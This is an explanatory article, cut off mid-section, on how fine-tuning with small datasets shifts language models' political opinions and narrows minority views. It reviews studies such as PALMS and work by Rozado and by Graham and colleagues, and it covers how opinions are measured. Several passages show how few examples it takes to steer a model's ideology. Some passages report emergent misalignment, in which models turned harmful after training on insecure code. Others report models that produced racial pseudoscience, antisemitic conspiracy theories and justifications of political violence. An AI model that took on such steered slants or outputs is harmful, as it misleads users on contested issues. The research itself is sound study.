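# How fine-tuning on small curated datasets shifts a language model's opinions and drops minority viewpoints

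## What it means for a language model to hold an opinion

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It produces sentences by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text. This is by far the largest stage of training, and it produces a base model, which can only continue the text it receives. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, usually to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning also changes the positions expressed in the model's answers on contested subjects, and it can make some positions almost disappear.

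Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the same 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. The base model took a right-wing position on health care, continuing "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but a left-wing position on abortion access, which it called "a right, not a privilege". The fine-tuned version described the Medicare proposal in neutral terms and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

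### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make each answer more probable given its prompt. Training does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 for an answer the model already gives half the time and 4.6 for one it gives one time in a hundred.

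Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Some methods first use human comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, and a run of either kind of training often lasts several.

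The datasets are small partly because people have to write, compare or check the examples, which costs money, and partly because the base model has already learned grammar and most of its facts. Datasets about opinions are also limited by the supply of usable questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, searched a large collection of US survey questions for those on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans differ, and found 200. They found 156 for a pair of education groups and 104 for a pair of religious groups. They had to reword each training question 25 times to have enough training material.

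### Opinions as distributions

If you ask a model the same contested question a hundred times, its replies will usually not all agree. Each reply takes a stance, which can be support, neutral or oppose, or one of the options in a survey question. Researchers treat the probabilities of these stances as the model's expressed opinion. Some papers, such as *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), average them over many questions on one topic.

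None of this requires the model to believe anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) say in a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that they do not regard models as having their own opinions, only as reflecting those of the people involved in designing them. For the same reason, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* of opinions "manifested in" models.

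A distribution can change in its average position or in its spread, and the two changes are easy to confuse. Suppose a model supports a proposal in 60% of its answers, stays neutral in 30% and opposes it in 10%. In the table, the average position is the mean of these stances, with support counted as 1, neutrality as 2 and opposition as 3. Spread is the entropy of the distribution, which is zero when every answer takes the same stance and 1.58 bits when the three are equally common.

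| Support / neutral / oppose | Average position | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 (start) | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 30 / 60 / 10 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 97 / 2 / 1 | 1.04 | 0.22 |

The move to 30/60/10 is a shift, which is a change in the average stance. Neutral replaces support as the most common answer, but the answers are as varied as before. The move to 97/2/1 is a narrowing, because the answers become less varied. Support is still the most common answer, but opposing answers drop from one in ten to one in a hundred.

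Narrowing often moves the average too. In the table, it moves the average further than the shift does because the probability piles up at one end of the scale. When the starting distribution is symmetrical, however, a model can narrow without moving its average. A model that goes from 25/50/25 to 1/98/1 keeps an average of exactly 2, so anyone who tracked only averages would miss the change.

Many evaluators set the model to always give its most likely answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model that splits its probability 60/30/10 across three options then produces the same output as one that splits it 97/2/1 across the same options. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns that this practice can suppress variation in a model's answers and make them more sensitive to wording.

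### Whose minority

A minority viewpoint is a view held by the smaller part of some group, so what counts as one depends on the group. The group can be a population, such as American adults, or the annotators, the people a developer pays or asks to label examples and compare answers. It can also be the dataset, in which case minority status is measured by the share of examples that express the view.

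A view can be in the minority among the public but in the majority among the people who label a model's training data. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned on human comparisons, relied on annotators who, as Santurkar and colleagues note, were predominantly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. A view held by 35% of American adults but 70% of young graduates would be a minority view in the population and a majority view among such annotators. If the developer then aggregates the annotators' labels by keeping only the majority label for each item, the view may end up in every example in the dataset.

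Experimenters can also choose the dataset share themselves. Liu and colleagues built eleven versions of their training data, in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples, regardless of what share of Americans gives those answers. They took each group's majority answer as its opinion, so the answers of Republicans who disagree with most Republicans were missing before any mixing began.

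### Measuring with survey questions

The most direct way to estimate a model's answer distribution is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Santurkar and colleagues built theirs, OpinionQA, from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects including guns, privacy and health. Thousands of Americans answered each poll and gave their age, party, religion and other details, so the researchers could compute an answer distribution for the public as a whole and for each of 60 groups.

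To get the model's distribution over answers, the researchers showed it a question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as the next piece of text. They ignored every other continuation and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one. They left out the option to refuse and compared refusals separately. They placed a closing option such as "neither" at the midpoint of the other options.

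The comparison between model and people uses the 1-Wasserstein distance: how much probability one has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. With N options the score for a question is

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions, with 1 for a perfect match. The steps matter. If every respondent chose "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", though several common measures of difference would rate the two misses equally.

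If the public splits 60/30/10 across three answers to a question, a model that splits 30/60/10 scores 0.85 and one that splits 97/2/1 scores 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. The first model has shifted toward a different answer and the second has narrowed to the majority answer, but the scores alone don't distinguish these changes. Telling them apart requires looking at the distributions themselves, which is how Santurkar and colleagues noticed that one fine-tuned OpenAI model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option.

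### What forced choice leaves out

A multiple-choice questionnaire cannot record an answer outside its list of options. Röttger and colleagues examined this limit with the Political Compass Test, in which respondents must agree or disagree with 62 propositions and have no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had used the test on language models pressed the model to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none on about a quarter of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid answers they read, 95 contained text stressing that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were plain refusals.

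They then compared multiple choice with free text, such as a blog post on the same proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The writing prompts also required a clear stance, so the option to stay neutral does not explain the reversals.

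Those models date from 2023, but a later test on newer ones had similar results. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten basic values for each of eight open models, first by questionnaire and then by the probability the model gave to realistic replies to everyday queries. The rankings from two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with the rankings from realistic replies. The questionnaires did predict which replies human participants identified with, so the weak correlation is specific to the models. The content of the questions matters as well as their format. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models leaned left on an abstract Swiss election questionnaire but not on concrete referendum proposals.

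*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), however, let models decline to choose in tests of social bias and found that preferences rarely moved by more than five percentage points. That result covers only the answers in which a model did choose, so it is little evidence of how often models would do so. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results on whether forced choice weakens or strengthens the measured values. Forced choice does seem able to create stances that are absent from free text, but correcting for this with a fixed adjustment seems unsafe.

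### Free text and its graders

The alternative is to let the model write and then classify what it wrote. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined writing requests from real chat logs ("write a blog about") with 212 political issues. Another language model graded each answer on a five-point scale from only favourable to only critical, with a separate class for refusals. The models still showed stances under this method. When the issues were worded neutrally, each of the eight models tested gave answers with the same grade at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues.

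The opinions a model expresses in free text still depend on the prompt. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, asked GPT 5.4 mini for information about climate change using two sets of prompts, both meant to be neutral. On a scale from −2 to +2, where negative values favour climate action, answers to the fill-in-the-blank prompts averaged −1.63 and answers to the more natural prompts averaged −0.39. The fixed wording of the fill-in-the-blank prompts mentioned "the appropriate policy response", which seems to have worked as a leading question.

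Measured opinions also depend on how accurately a model grades the answers. IssueBench labelled 500 answers by hand and tested 13 models as graders against those labels. The best scored 0.77 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook a favourable answer for a critical one. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's grades and agreed with 92%.

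A grader can be that accurate and still lean politically. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) gave three grading models one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one deliberately balanced answer to score from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The balanced answer averaged +15.5. The three graders gave it similar scores, so agreement between graders does not rule out a shared lean. However, there was only one balanced text, and it may itself have leaned slightly. Chalkidis used graders from China, Europe and the United States and found that their scores differed most on the war in Ukraine, with the Chinese model deviating most. *Poli-Bias* (2026) reports more reassuring results on international conflicts. A second grader ranked the models consistently with the first, and masking the countries' names changed the scores little.

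A grader's constant lean does limited damage to a study of fine-tuning. If the grader places every answer 15 points too far left, subtracting the score before training from the score after removes the error. The error does not cancel if the lean depends on the style of the answer, because fine-tuning changes style a great deal.

### A model that always says people disagree

Language models often answer contested questions by saying that people disagree. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that GPT gave neutral or ambivalent answers at least half the time on 77 of 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election.

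This model does have an expressed opinion under the definition above, namely 0/100/0. If it had been at 45/10/45 before fine-tuning, its average would not have shifted, but its spread would have narrowed completely, to zero. The definition measures variety across answers, so it counts this as complete narrowing even if every answer now sets out both sides and the earlier version gave one side at a time. Variety within a single answer needs its own measurement.

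Chalkidis points out that the label "neutral" covers a balanced survey of the arguments, a reluctance to commit and real ambivalence, and that an average of zero can also come from one-sided answers that cancel out. The smallest models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* got central scores because they failed to engage with the propositions at all. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue that a middle option is no substitute for an explicit option not to answer. They used a separate category for declining and found that ChatGPT 3.5 took no side in 92.55% of its answers to political statements, and a small Llama model in 55%.

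OpinionQA would assign the same model a quite different opinion. Suppose the model begins its answer to a three-option question with "People disagree" 99% of the time, with A 0.6% of the time, B 0.3% and C 0.1%. The method discards the 99% and rescales the rest, so it records the model's opinion as 60% A, 30% B and 10% C.

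## Changing a model's views with a few dozen to a few hundred examples

Developers can change a model's stance on a subject with very little data if all the examples take the same position. The arithmetic of a single training step explains why, and also shows that the number of passes over the examples can matter as much as the number of examples.

### A single training step

A model first gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of an answer is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers. If the model chooses among a few fixed options, one step of SFT changes the logits as follows:

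logit of the example's answer: rises by s × (1 − p)

logit of every other answer: falls by s × p

Here p is the current probability of the answer whose logit is changing, and s is the step size, which the developer chooses.

Suppose a model supports a proposal in 50% of its answers, stays neutral in 30% and opposes it in 20%, and a developer trains it on one example that opposes the proposal. With a step size of 1, the logit for opposition rises by 0.8, while the logits for support and neutrality fall by 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of opposition rises from 20% to about 46%, and a second pass over the same example raises it to 66%. The table continues the calculation, with support counted as 1, neutrality as 2 and opposition as 3.

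| Passes | Support / neutral / oppose | Average position | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 31 / 23 / 46 | 2.15 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 19 / 15 / 66 | 2.47 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 10 / 8 / 82 | 2.72 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 4 / 3 / 93 | 2.89 | 0.44 |

The first pass shifts the model's opinion a long way and makes its answers slightly more varied. Further passes still move the average, but they also remove most of the variety. The steps get smaller as the trained answer becomes more probable, but they never reverse, because no example supports a different answer. Repeated epochs on consistent examples therefore push the model toward giving the same answer every time, until the developer stops training. By the same formula, an example has little effect if the model already agrees with it. At a probability of 98%, a step raises the logit by only 0.02.

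Unlike this toy, real training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a step on one question can change its answers on subjects that the data never mention. A written answer is also a long string of word fragments, each with its own step, so much of the training goes into tone and format. Developers usually average the steps over a batch of examples and keep them small. Many also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the direction and shape of the change, but not how many examples a real model needs.

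### PALMS

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) was the first clear demonstration that a small dataset can change a large language model's views. At OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight versions of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They picked eight sensitive categories and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On health, it should oppose non-conventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment; on human characteristics, treat beauty and likeability as subjective; and on politics, stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake.

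The dataset had 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and the other ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), a summary for the public, gives the dataset's size as about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes used to train GPT-3. (The percentage printed in the summary is a hundred times too small.) Fine-tuning lasted two epochs. The largest model used batches of four examples, so its weights were updated only 40 times.

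Solaiman and Dennison asked each model 40 new questions and collected three answers to each question. Three people, who didn't know which model had produced which answer, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. For the largest model, the mean of the eight category averages rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The gain was largest for human characteristics, from 2.55 to 4.35, and smallest for terrorism, from 3.26 to 3.47. The political category rose from 2.38 to 3.58.

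One test question in the category with the largest gain was "Who is the most beautiful person?" The original model described an old man with grandchildren, and the fine-tuned one began with "It depends on who you ask." The training data included the question "What makes a person beautiful?", so fine-tuning had taught this answer almost directly. However, 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the dataset.

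Solaiman and Dennison also measured toxicity with a classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The fine-tuned models scored lower on average than the originals. Both the ratings and the toxicity scores improved most in the largest model, although its original version was also the most toxic and so had the most room to improve. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that the number of examples needed might fall steadily as models grow exponentially, but eight sizes of one model family are weak evidence for such a law.

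As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned the same models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, similar in length to the answers and not selected for any stance. Toxicity in these models fell between that of the originals and that of the models trained on the 80 answers, so well-edited prose accounts for only part of the improvement. However, the snippets were not questions and answers, and the original GPT-3 sometimes went off topic. Some of the gain in ratings may therefore come from learning to answer the question. The researchers mention a more direct control, a dataset built on the opposite values, but did not run it.

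They also warned that setting positions for large groups "risks marginalizing minority voices". Their own positions came from a US perspective. The health position extends to traditional herbal medicine, so the model was supposed to oppose a view that is ordinary in some communities. The ratings could not reveal disagreement with this position, because raters had to judge whether an answer matched it, whatever they thought of it. The raters were 74% white and all under 55.

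### Large political datasets

Later researchers tried to change models' political positions directly, some with far more data. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, for two epochs each. The right-leaning copy received 31,848 snippets from magazines such as *National Review* and writers such as Roger Scruton, about 400 times as many texts as PALMS used. The left-leaning copy received 34,434 snippets from publications such as *The Atlantic*. The third, "depolarizing" copy received 14,293 longer snippets meant to combine left and right perspectives.

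Rozado then gave the three models eleven political orientation tests. The left and right models moved to their intended sides, and the depolarizing model scored nearer the centre. Rozado had generated some of the training text by asking GPT-3.5 for left-leaning or right-leaning answers, so the original model could already produce both kinds. Fine-tuning made one of them the default. Solaiman and Dennison suspected something similar in GPT-3, whose original training text was so broad that it could support nearly any position. Small datasets probably work in large part because they select among views that the model can already express.

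Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, did the same with two smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took posts from Truth Social for the right-leaning data and from Reddit for the left-leaning data, and used a larger Llama model to discard posts that did not express the intended ideology. The larger model also wrote an instruction to go with each remaining post, which gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for SFT. For DPO, Agiza and colleagues built preference datasets of 2,800 and 2,300 examples. Each example paired an answer from the intended side with one from the other.

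GPT-4 scored the models' answers to five prompts on a scale from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the models also took the Political Compass Test. Both kinds of dataset moved them toward the intended side. Training on unstructured text without instructions was much less effective, so the format of the data mattered as well as its politics. The five prompts are a narrow basis for a score, since one was about Donald Trump, one about Bernie Sanders, one about the Republican Party and two about the model's own ideology.

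Neither study included a control trained on neutral text, which can also change a model's score on a political test. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, later fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. The neutral datasets changed the test scores about as often as the political ones. Llama 3 8B's social score, for example, changed significantly after fine-tuning on each of the four neutral datasets and on three of the four political ones.

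A changed Political Compass score is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of its training data. The direction of the change is better evidence. Kamal and colleagues counted significant changes in either direction, whereas Rozado and PoliTune used opposite data to move copies of the same model in opposite directions, a result that random drift would not reliably produce.

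A comparison on a newer model also suggests that the content of the training text influences which views a model adopts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes copies of Qwen3-8B trained on matched political text from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. In simulated debates, the original model and the Wikipedia copy more readily adopted the views of left-leaning users. The Grokipedia copy was more receptive to right-leaning users, especially those on the radical right.

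### Two to three dozen pairs

The smallest datasets come from Wachter and colleagues, who needed left-leaning and right-leaning models to calibrate their test of political bias. They wrote questions with one- or two-sentence answers, based on a psychological scale that measures conservatism with 12 items, such as abortion and welfare benefits. They trained the left-leaning version of Llama 3.2 1B on 16 question-answer pairs and the right-leaning version on 33, both for 20 epochs. They trained the left-leaning version of GPT-3.5 for 10 epochs and the right-leaning version for 5. They describe the amount of data overall as two to three dozen pairs.

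Most visibly, the models began to take sides. GPT-3.5 declined to take a side in about 93% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 0.4% in the left-leaning version and 1.7% in the right-leaning one. For the small Llama model, the share fell from 55% to 4% and 13%, respectively.

Such a change may have little to do with politics, because a model trained only on opinionated examples may mainly learn to express opinions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) raises this problem about its own results. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment, however, the left and right versions also ended up on opposite sides of the original model, so the content of the pairs did determine the direction of the change.

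The size of that gap is harder to interpret. Wachter and colleagues scored six models using item response theory, a statistical method that gives more weight to statements that separate respondents well. They fitted the weights to those same models' answers, and they had trained four of the six to disagree. The test statements also came from the same psychological framework as the training pairs. The experiment shows that a few dozen pairs can set a model's stance on the subjects they cover, but the scores don't reliably measure how far the stance moved.

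### Training on survey answers

*Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the toy calculation, because its training answers were single digits. Nie and colleagues wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values, such as "I believe that open and honest communication is key". The model rated each statement's importance from 1 to 6. Combining the statements with differently worded instructions gave 16,000 samples. In each run, Nie and colleagues lowered the ratings for one value and kept the model's own ratings for the other 19. Training lasted up to 10 epochs and ended early if the model stopped improving.

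Their control was stricter than PALMS's. They trained another copy of each model in the same way on its own unchanged ratings, so the two copies' training data differed only in the ratings for the chosen value. On statements held out of training, ratings for that value fell by an average of 2.03 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.24 in Qwen3 8B and 1.87 in Falcon3 7B. Ratings for the other values moved by only 0.12 to 0.21 points.

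Nie and colleagues then looked for the same change outside questionnaires, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdict that someone who cared little about that value would give. The models' verdicts moved in the expected direction by 11.4 percentage points in Qwen3, 2.9 in Llama and 0.9 in Falcon. These figures overstate the change because they add the fall in one verdict to the rise in the others, which counts much of the same movement twice.

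The transfer also depended on which value was lowered. In Qwen3, lowering personal security moved verdicts by 34 points, but lowering interpersonal conformity moved them 7 points in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues attribute that failure to their statements, which covered matters like saying please and thank you, while the Reddit posts were about difficult relationships.

Experiments with text-based adventure games changed several values at once. A profile meant to reduce power-seeking lowered Qwen3's power-seeking score from 128 to 102, where 100 is the score of a player who chooses at random. Falcon hardly changed under any profile, so a large change in survey answers can come with almost no change in behaviour.

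### What counts as small

The table puts the studies in order of the number of training examples.

| Study | Examples | Epochs | Model | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 16 left, 33 right | 20 | Llama 3.2 1B | Share of answers that take no side | 55% to 4% (left) and 13% (right) |
| Wachter and colleagues | A few dozen | 10 left, 5 right | GPT-3.5 | Share of answers that take no side | 93% to 0.4% (left) and 1.7% (right) |
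| Solaiman and Dennison | 80 | 2 | GPT-3 175B | Human rating of match to position, 1 to 5 | 2.88 to 3.92 |
| Agiza and colleagues, DPO | 2,300 left, 2,800 right | Not given | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | GPT-4 score, Political Compass | Toward the intended side |
| Agiza and colleagues, SFT | 11,000 left, 9,000 right | Not given | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | GPT-4 score, Political Compass | Toward the intended side |
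| Nie and colleagues | 16,000, from 594 statements | Up to 10 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Falcon3 7B | Rating of the chosen value, 1 to 6 | Down 2.03, 2.24 and 1.87 |
| Rozado | 34,434 left, 31,848 right, 14,293 depolarizing | 2 | GPT-3.5 | Eleven political tests | Toward the intended position |

All these datasets are tiny next to the text that trained the base models, but their sample counts are not directly comparable. The 16,000 samples in Survey-to-Behavior include about 27 wordings of each statement, and each run changed the ratings for only one value in 20. On average, about 30 distinct statements received new ratings, which is close to the number of pairs that Wachter and colleagues used. Rozado's snippets, by contrast, were mostly different texts.

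The number of examples is also a poor measure of the amount of training. The left-leaning Llama model was trained on 16 pairs 20 times each, or 320 presentations, while the largest PALMS model was trained on 80 texts twice each, or 160. With the batch sizes used, both runs updated the weights about 40 times.

In the toy calculation, ten passes over one example have the same effect as one pass over ten identical examples. Real examples differ in wording and subject, so views learned from a varied dataset should carry over better to new questions, while many passes over a few examples may teach the model their exact wording. To separate the effects of dataset size and repetition, an experimenter would have to vary the number of examples and the number of passes independently and measure the model's stance each time.

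None of these studies measured how a model's views change with the number of examples. Solaiman and Dennison varied the number in a pilot and found that about 60 were enough, but they were measuring punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question. That figure is often the closest this literature comes to a minimum dataset size, though it applies to format rather than values. PoliTune tracked scores during training but didn't vary the size of the dataset. Wachter and colleagues chose the number of epochs for GPT-3.5 that gave the best results.

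*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o mini for a related task, labelling news articles as left, centre or right, using training sets of 150 to 2,000 examples and either 3 or 10 epochs. More data did not always improve accuracy, which at 3 epochs fell from 52 out of 100 without fine-tuning to 33 with 150 examples and 25 with 300. Labelling articles is a different skill from expressing opinions, but the effect of fine-tuning on opinions may also not grow smoothly with the number of examples.

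Solaiman and Dennison also wondered whether a developer could put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, but all 80 would not fit in a GPT-3 prompt. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) compared the two methods on GPT-4.1, using left-leaning and right-leaning answers about economics. Examples in the prompt indicated which way the model would move, but fine-tuning on the same examples moved it further, including on subjects outside economics.

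## How training on one subject changes opinions on others

Fine-tuning a model on answers about economics may also change its answers about prisons. This is spillover, a shift on subjects that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. PALMS doesn't demonstrate spillover, because Solaiman and Dennison wrote the training answers and test questions for the same eight positions.

### Telling spillover apart from forgetting and tone

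Two other effects of fine-tuning can look like spillover. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests and stay neutral on others, and further training on almost any data can weaken this behavior, so the model gives more one-sided or offensive answers. Fine-tuning also changes tone, and a grader may mistake a confident, professorial tone for a political position.

One way to separate these effects is to train two copies of a model on opposite answers to the same questions. If the answers match in style, forgetting and tone should change both copies in about the same way, while spillover should move them apart. Suppose left-leaning data move the average stance on some other subject by L, and right-leaning data move it by R. Then:

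part that depends on the politics of the data = (L − R) / 2

part common to both datasets = (L + R) / 2

If L is +0.3 and R is +0.1, for example, both copies moved left, and only 0.1 of the movement depended on the politics of the data. The split is rough because it assumes the two parts add together and the two datasets are equally strong.

### Political data, insecure code and bird names

The first clear evidence that training on one political topic changes a model's opinions on others came from openly political data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) collected about 6,000 questions on six topics, such as race and immigration, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers that leaned one way on a single topic, excluding questions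 that touched on the other five.

GPT-4 graded the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). Both models moved toward the political leaning of their training data on most topics, including topics the data didn't cover. GPT-3.5, for example, became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. In a smaller test, training on 100 right-leaning answers about gender moved Llama 2 well to the right on race and the economy but hardly at all on immigration.

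Chen and colleagues prompted the models to answer from a distinct left, right or neutral perspective, which probably produced more partisan answers than ordinary questions would have.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a related effect using data with no political content. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then behaved harmfully on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The second control suggests that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the code as well as its flaws.

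Betley and colleagues later got similar results with data that looked harmless. After training on outdated bird names, GPT-4.1 answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) also lists a pro-Israel slant among the side effects of the datasets in Betley's study. But the bird-name effect depends heavily on the model. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), it was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

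### Economics, music and workplace advice

Graham and colleagues tested whether narrow data that a company might use could change a model's political opinions. They built single-subject datasets of 50 to 200 questions and answers.

For the largest, they wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 wrote a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer to each question in dry academic prose, with instructions to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. Using a Claude model to write data for a GPT model reduced the risk of passing on hidden traits, which can happen between models of the same family.

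The other datasets covered several subjects:

- **Music:** 100 questions, with answers that favoured country music (right) or pop, indie and hip-hop (left).
- **Food safety:** 100 questions, with scientific answers, accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, or pseudoscience.
- **Workplace policy:** 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant who emphasises diversity and inclusion.
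- **Business and finance:** 62 practical questions, with left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers.

The researchers checked that the answers stayed on their subject and, apart from the pseudoscience, were factually defensible. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset for four epochs, one example at a time. They made 800 updates for the economics data and 200 for the workplace data.

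A GPT-4.1 grader scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each test question, Graham and colleagues calculated:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

A positive shift is a move to the left. The original GPT-4.1 scored about 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint. The researchers averaged the shifts over ten categories, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste, and repeated much of the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google.

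| Training data | Examples | Shift in GPT-4.1 | Shift in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, left | 200 | +0.168 | +0.087 |
| Economics, right | 200 | −0.186 | −0.039 |
| Economics, balanced | 200 | −0.05 | −0.060 |
| Business and finance, left | 62 | +0.131 | Not tested |
| Business and finance, right | 62 | −0.135 | Not tested |
| Workplace policy | 50 | +0.152 | +0.046 |
| Music, left | 100 | +0.15 | +0.024 |
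| Music, right | 100 | −0.22 | −0.038 |

The GPT-4.1 figures for music and balanced economics come from a second set of scores. In that set, the left and right economics data each moved the model by about 0.20.

In GPT-4.1, nearly all of the economics effect depended on the politics of the data. The part that depended on politics is 0.177 by the formula above, and the common part is −0.009. Scores on criminal justice moved by −0.32 after right-leaning training and +0.20 after left-leaning training. The researchers also asked 46 control questions with no obvious politics, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these moved by only −0.02 and +0.05.

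The workplace data had about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics data, with a quarter as many examples. But some workplace answers expressed opinions on contested issues such as pronouns, so a reader could probably have guessed which way the model would move. The music answers also contained clues. One right-leaning answer recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which expresses a moral attitude as well as a taste in music.

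Opinions shifted in the same directions in tests without a grader. When the original GPT-4.1 had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, it chose the left-leaning one 70% of the time. The share rose to 86% after left-leaning economics training and fell to 42% after right-leaning training. But many of the right-trained model's new preferences were weak. Reversing the order of the two options changed its usual choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model.

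Training GPT-4.1 on 100 right-leaning answers about music had a particularly large effect on its responses to a German voting-advice questionnaire. Its responses agreed most with the Greens (86%) before training and with the far-right AfD (89%) afterward.

Graham and colleagues also tried human-written text from think tanks' question-and-answer pages. Training GPT-4.1 on 92 left-leaning examples caused a shift of +0.11, and training it on 147 right-leaning examples caused a shift of −0.07. The effect therefore doesn't require AI-written data, but these pages were openly about policy, so they are a weaker test of how far it spreads to other subjects.

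### Five examples in the prompt

The same experiment compared fine-tuning with prompting. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's prompt and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this prompt produced most of the effect of fine-tuning.

On other subjects, prompting matched fine-tuning more closely with left-leaning examples than with right-leaning ones. Five left-leaning economics examples in the prompt moved the model's opinions left by an average of 0.15 across the ten categories, compared with 0.20 for fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved them right by an average of only 0.01, also compared with 0.20, and moved opinions on criminal justice left. A developer could therefore have used the prompt to predict the spillover from the left-leaning data, but not most of the spillover from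 the right-leaning data.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from fine-tuning itself, because the prompt contained five examples and the fine-tuning dataset contained 200. GPT-4.1 accepts far longer prompts than GPT-3 did, so a fairer test would put all 200 examples in the prompt.

### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models presented racial pseudoscience as fact, defended antisemitic conspiracy theories or justified political violence. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing answers and 85 for extreme left-wing ones to measure how often this happened. The grader scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

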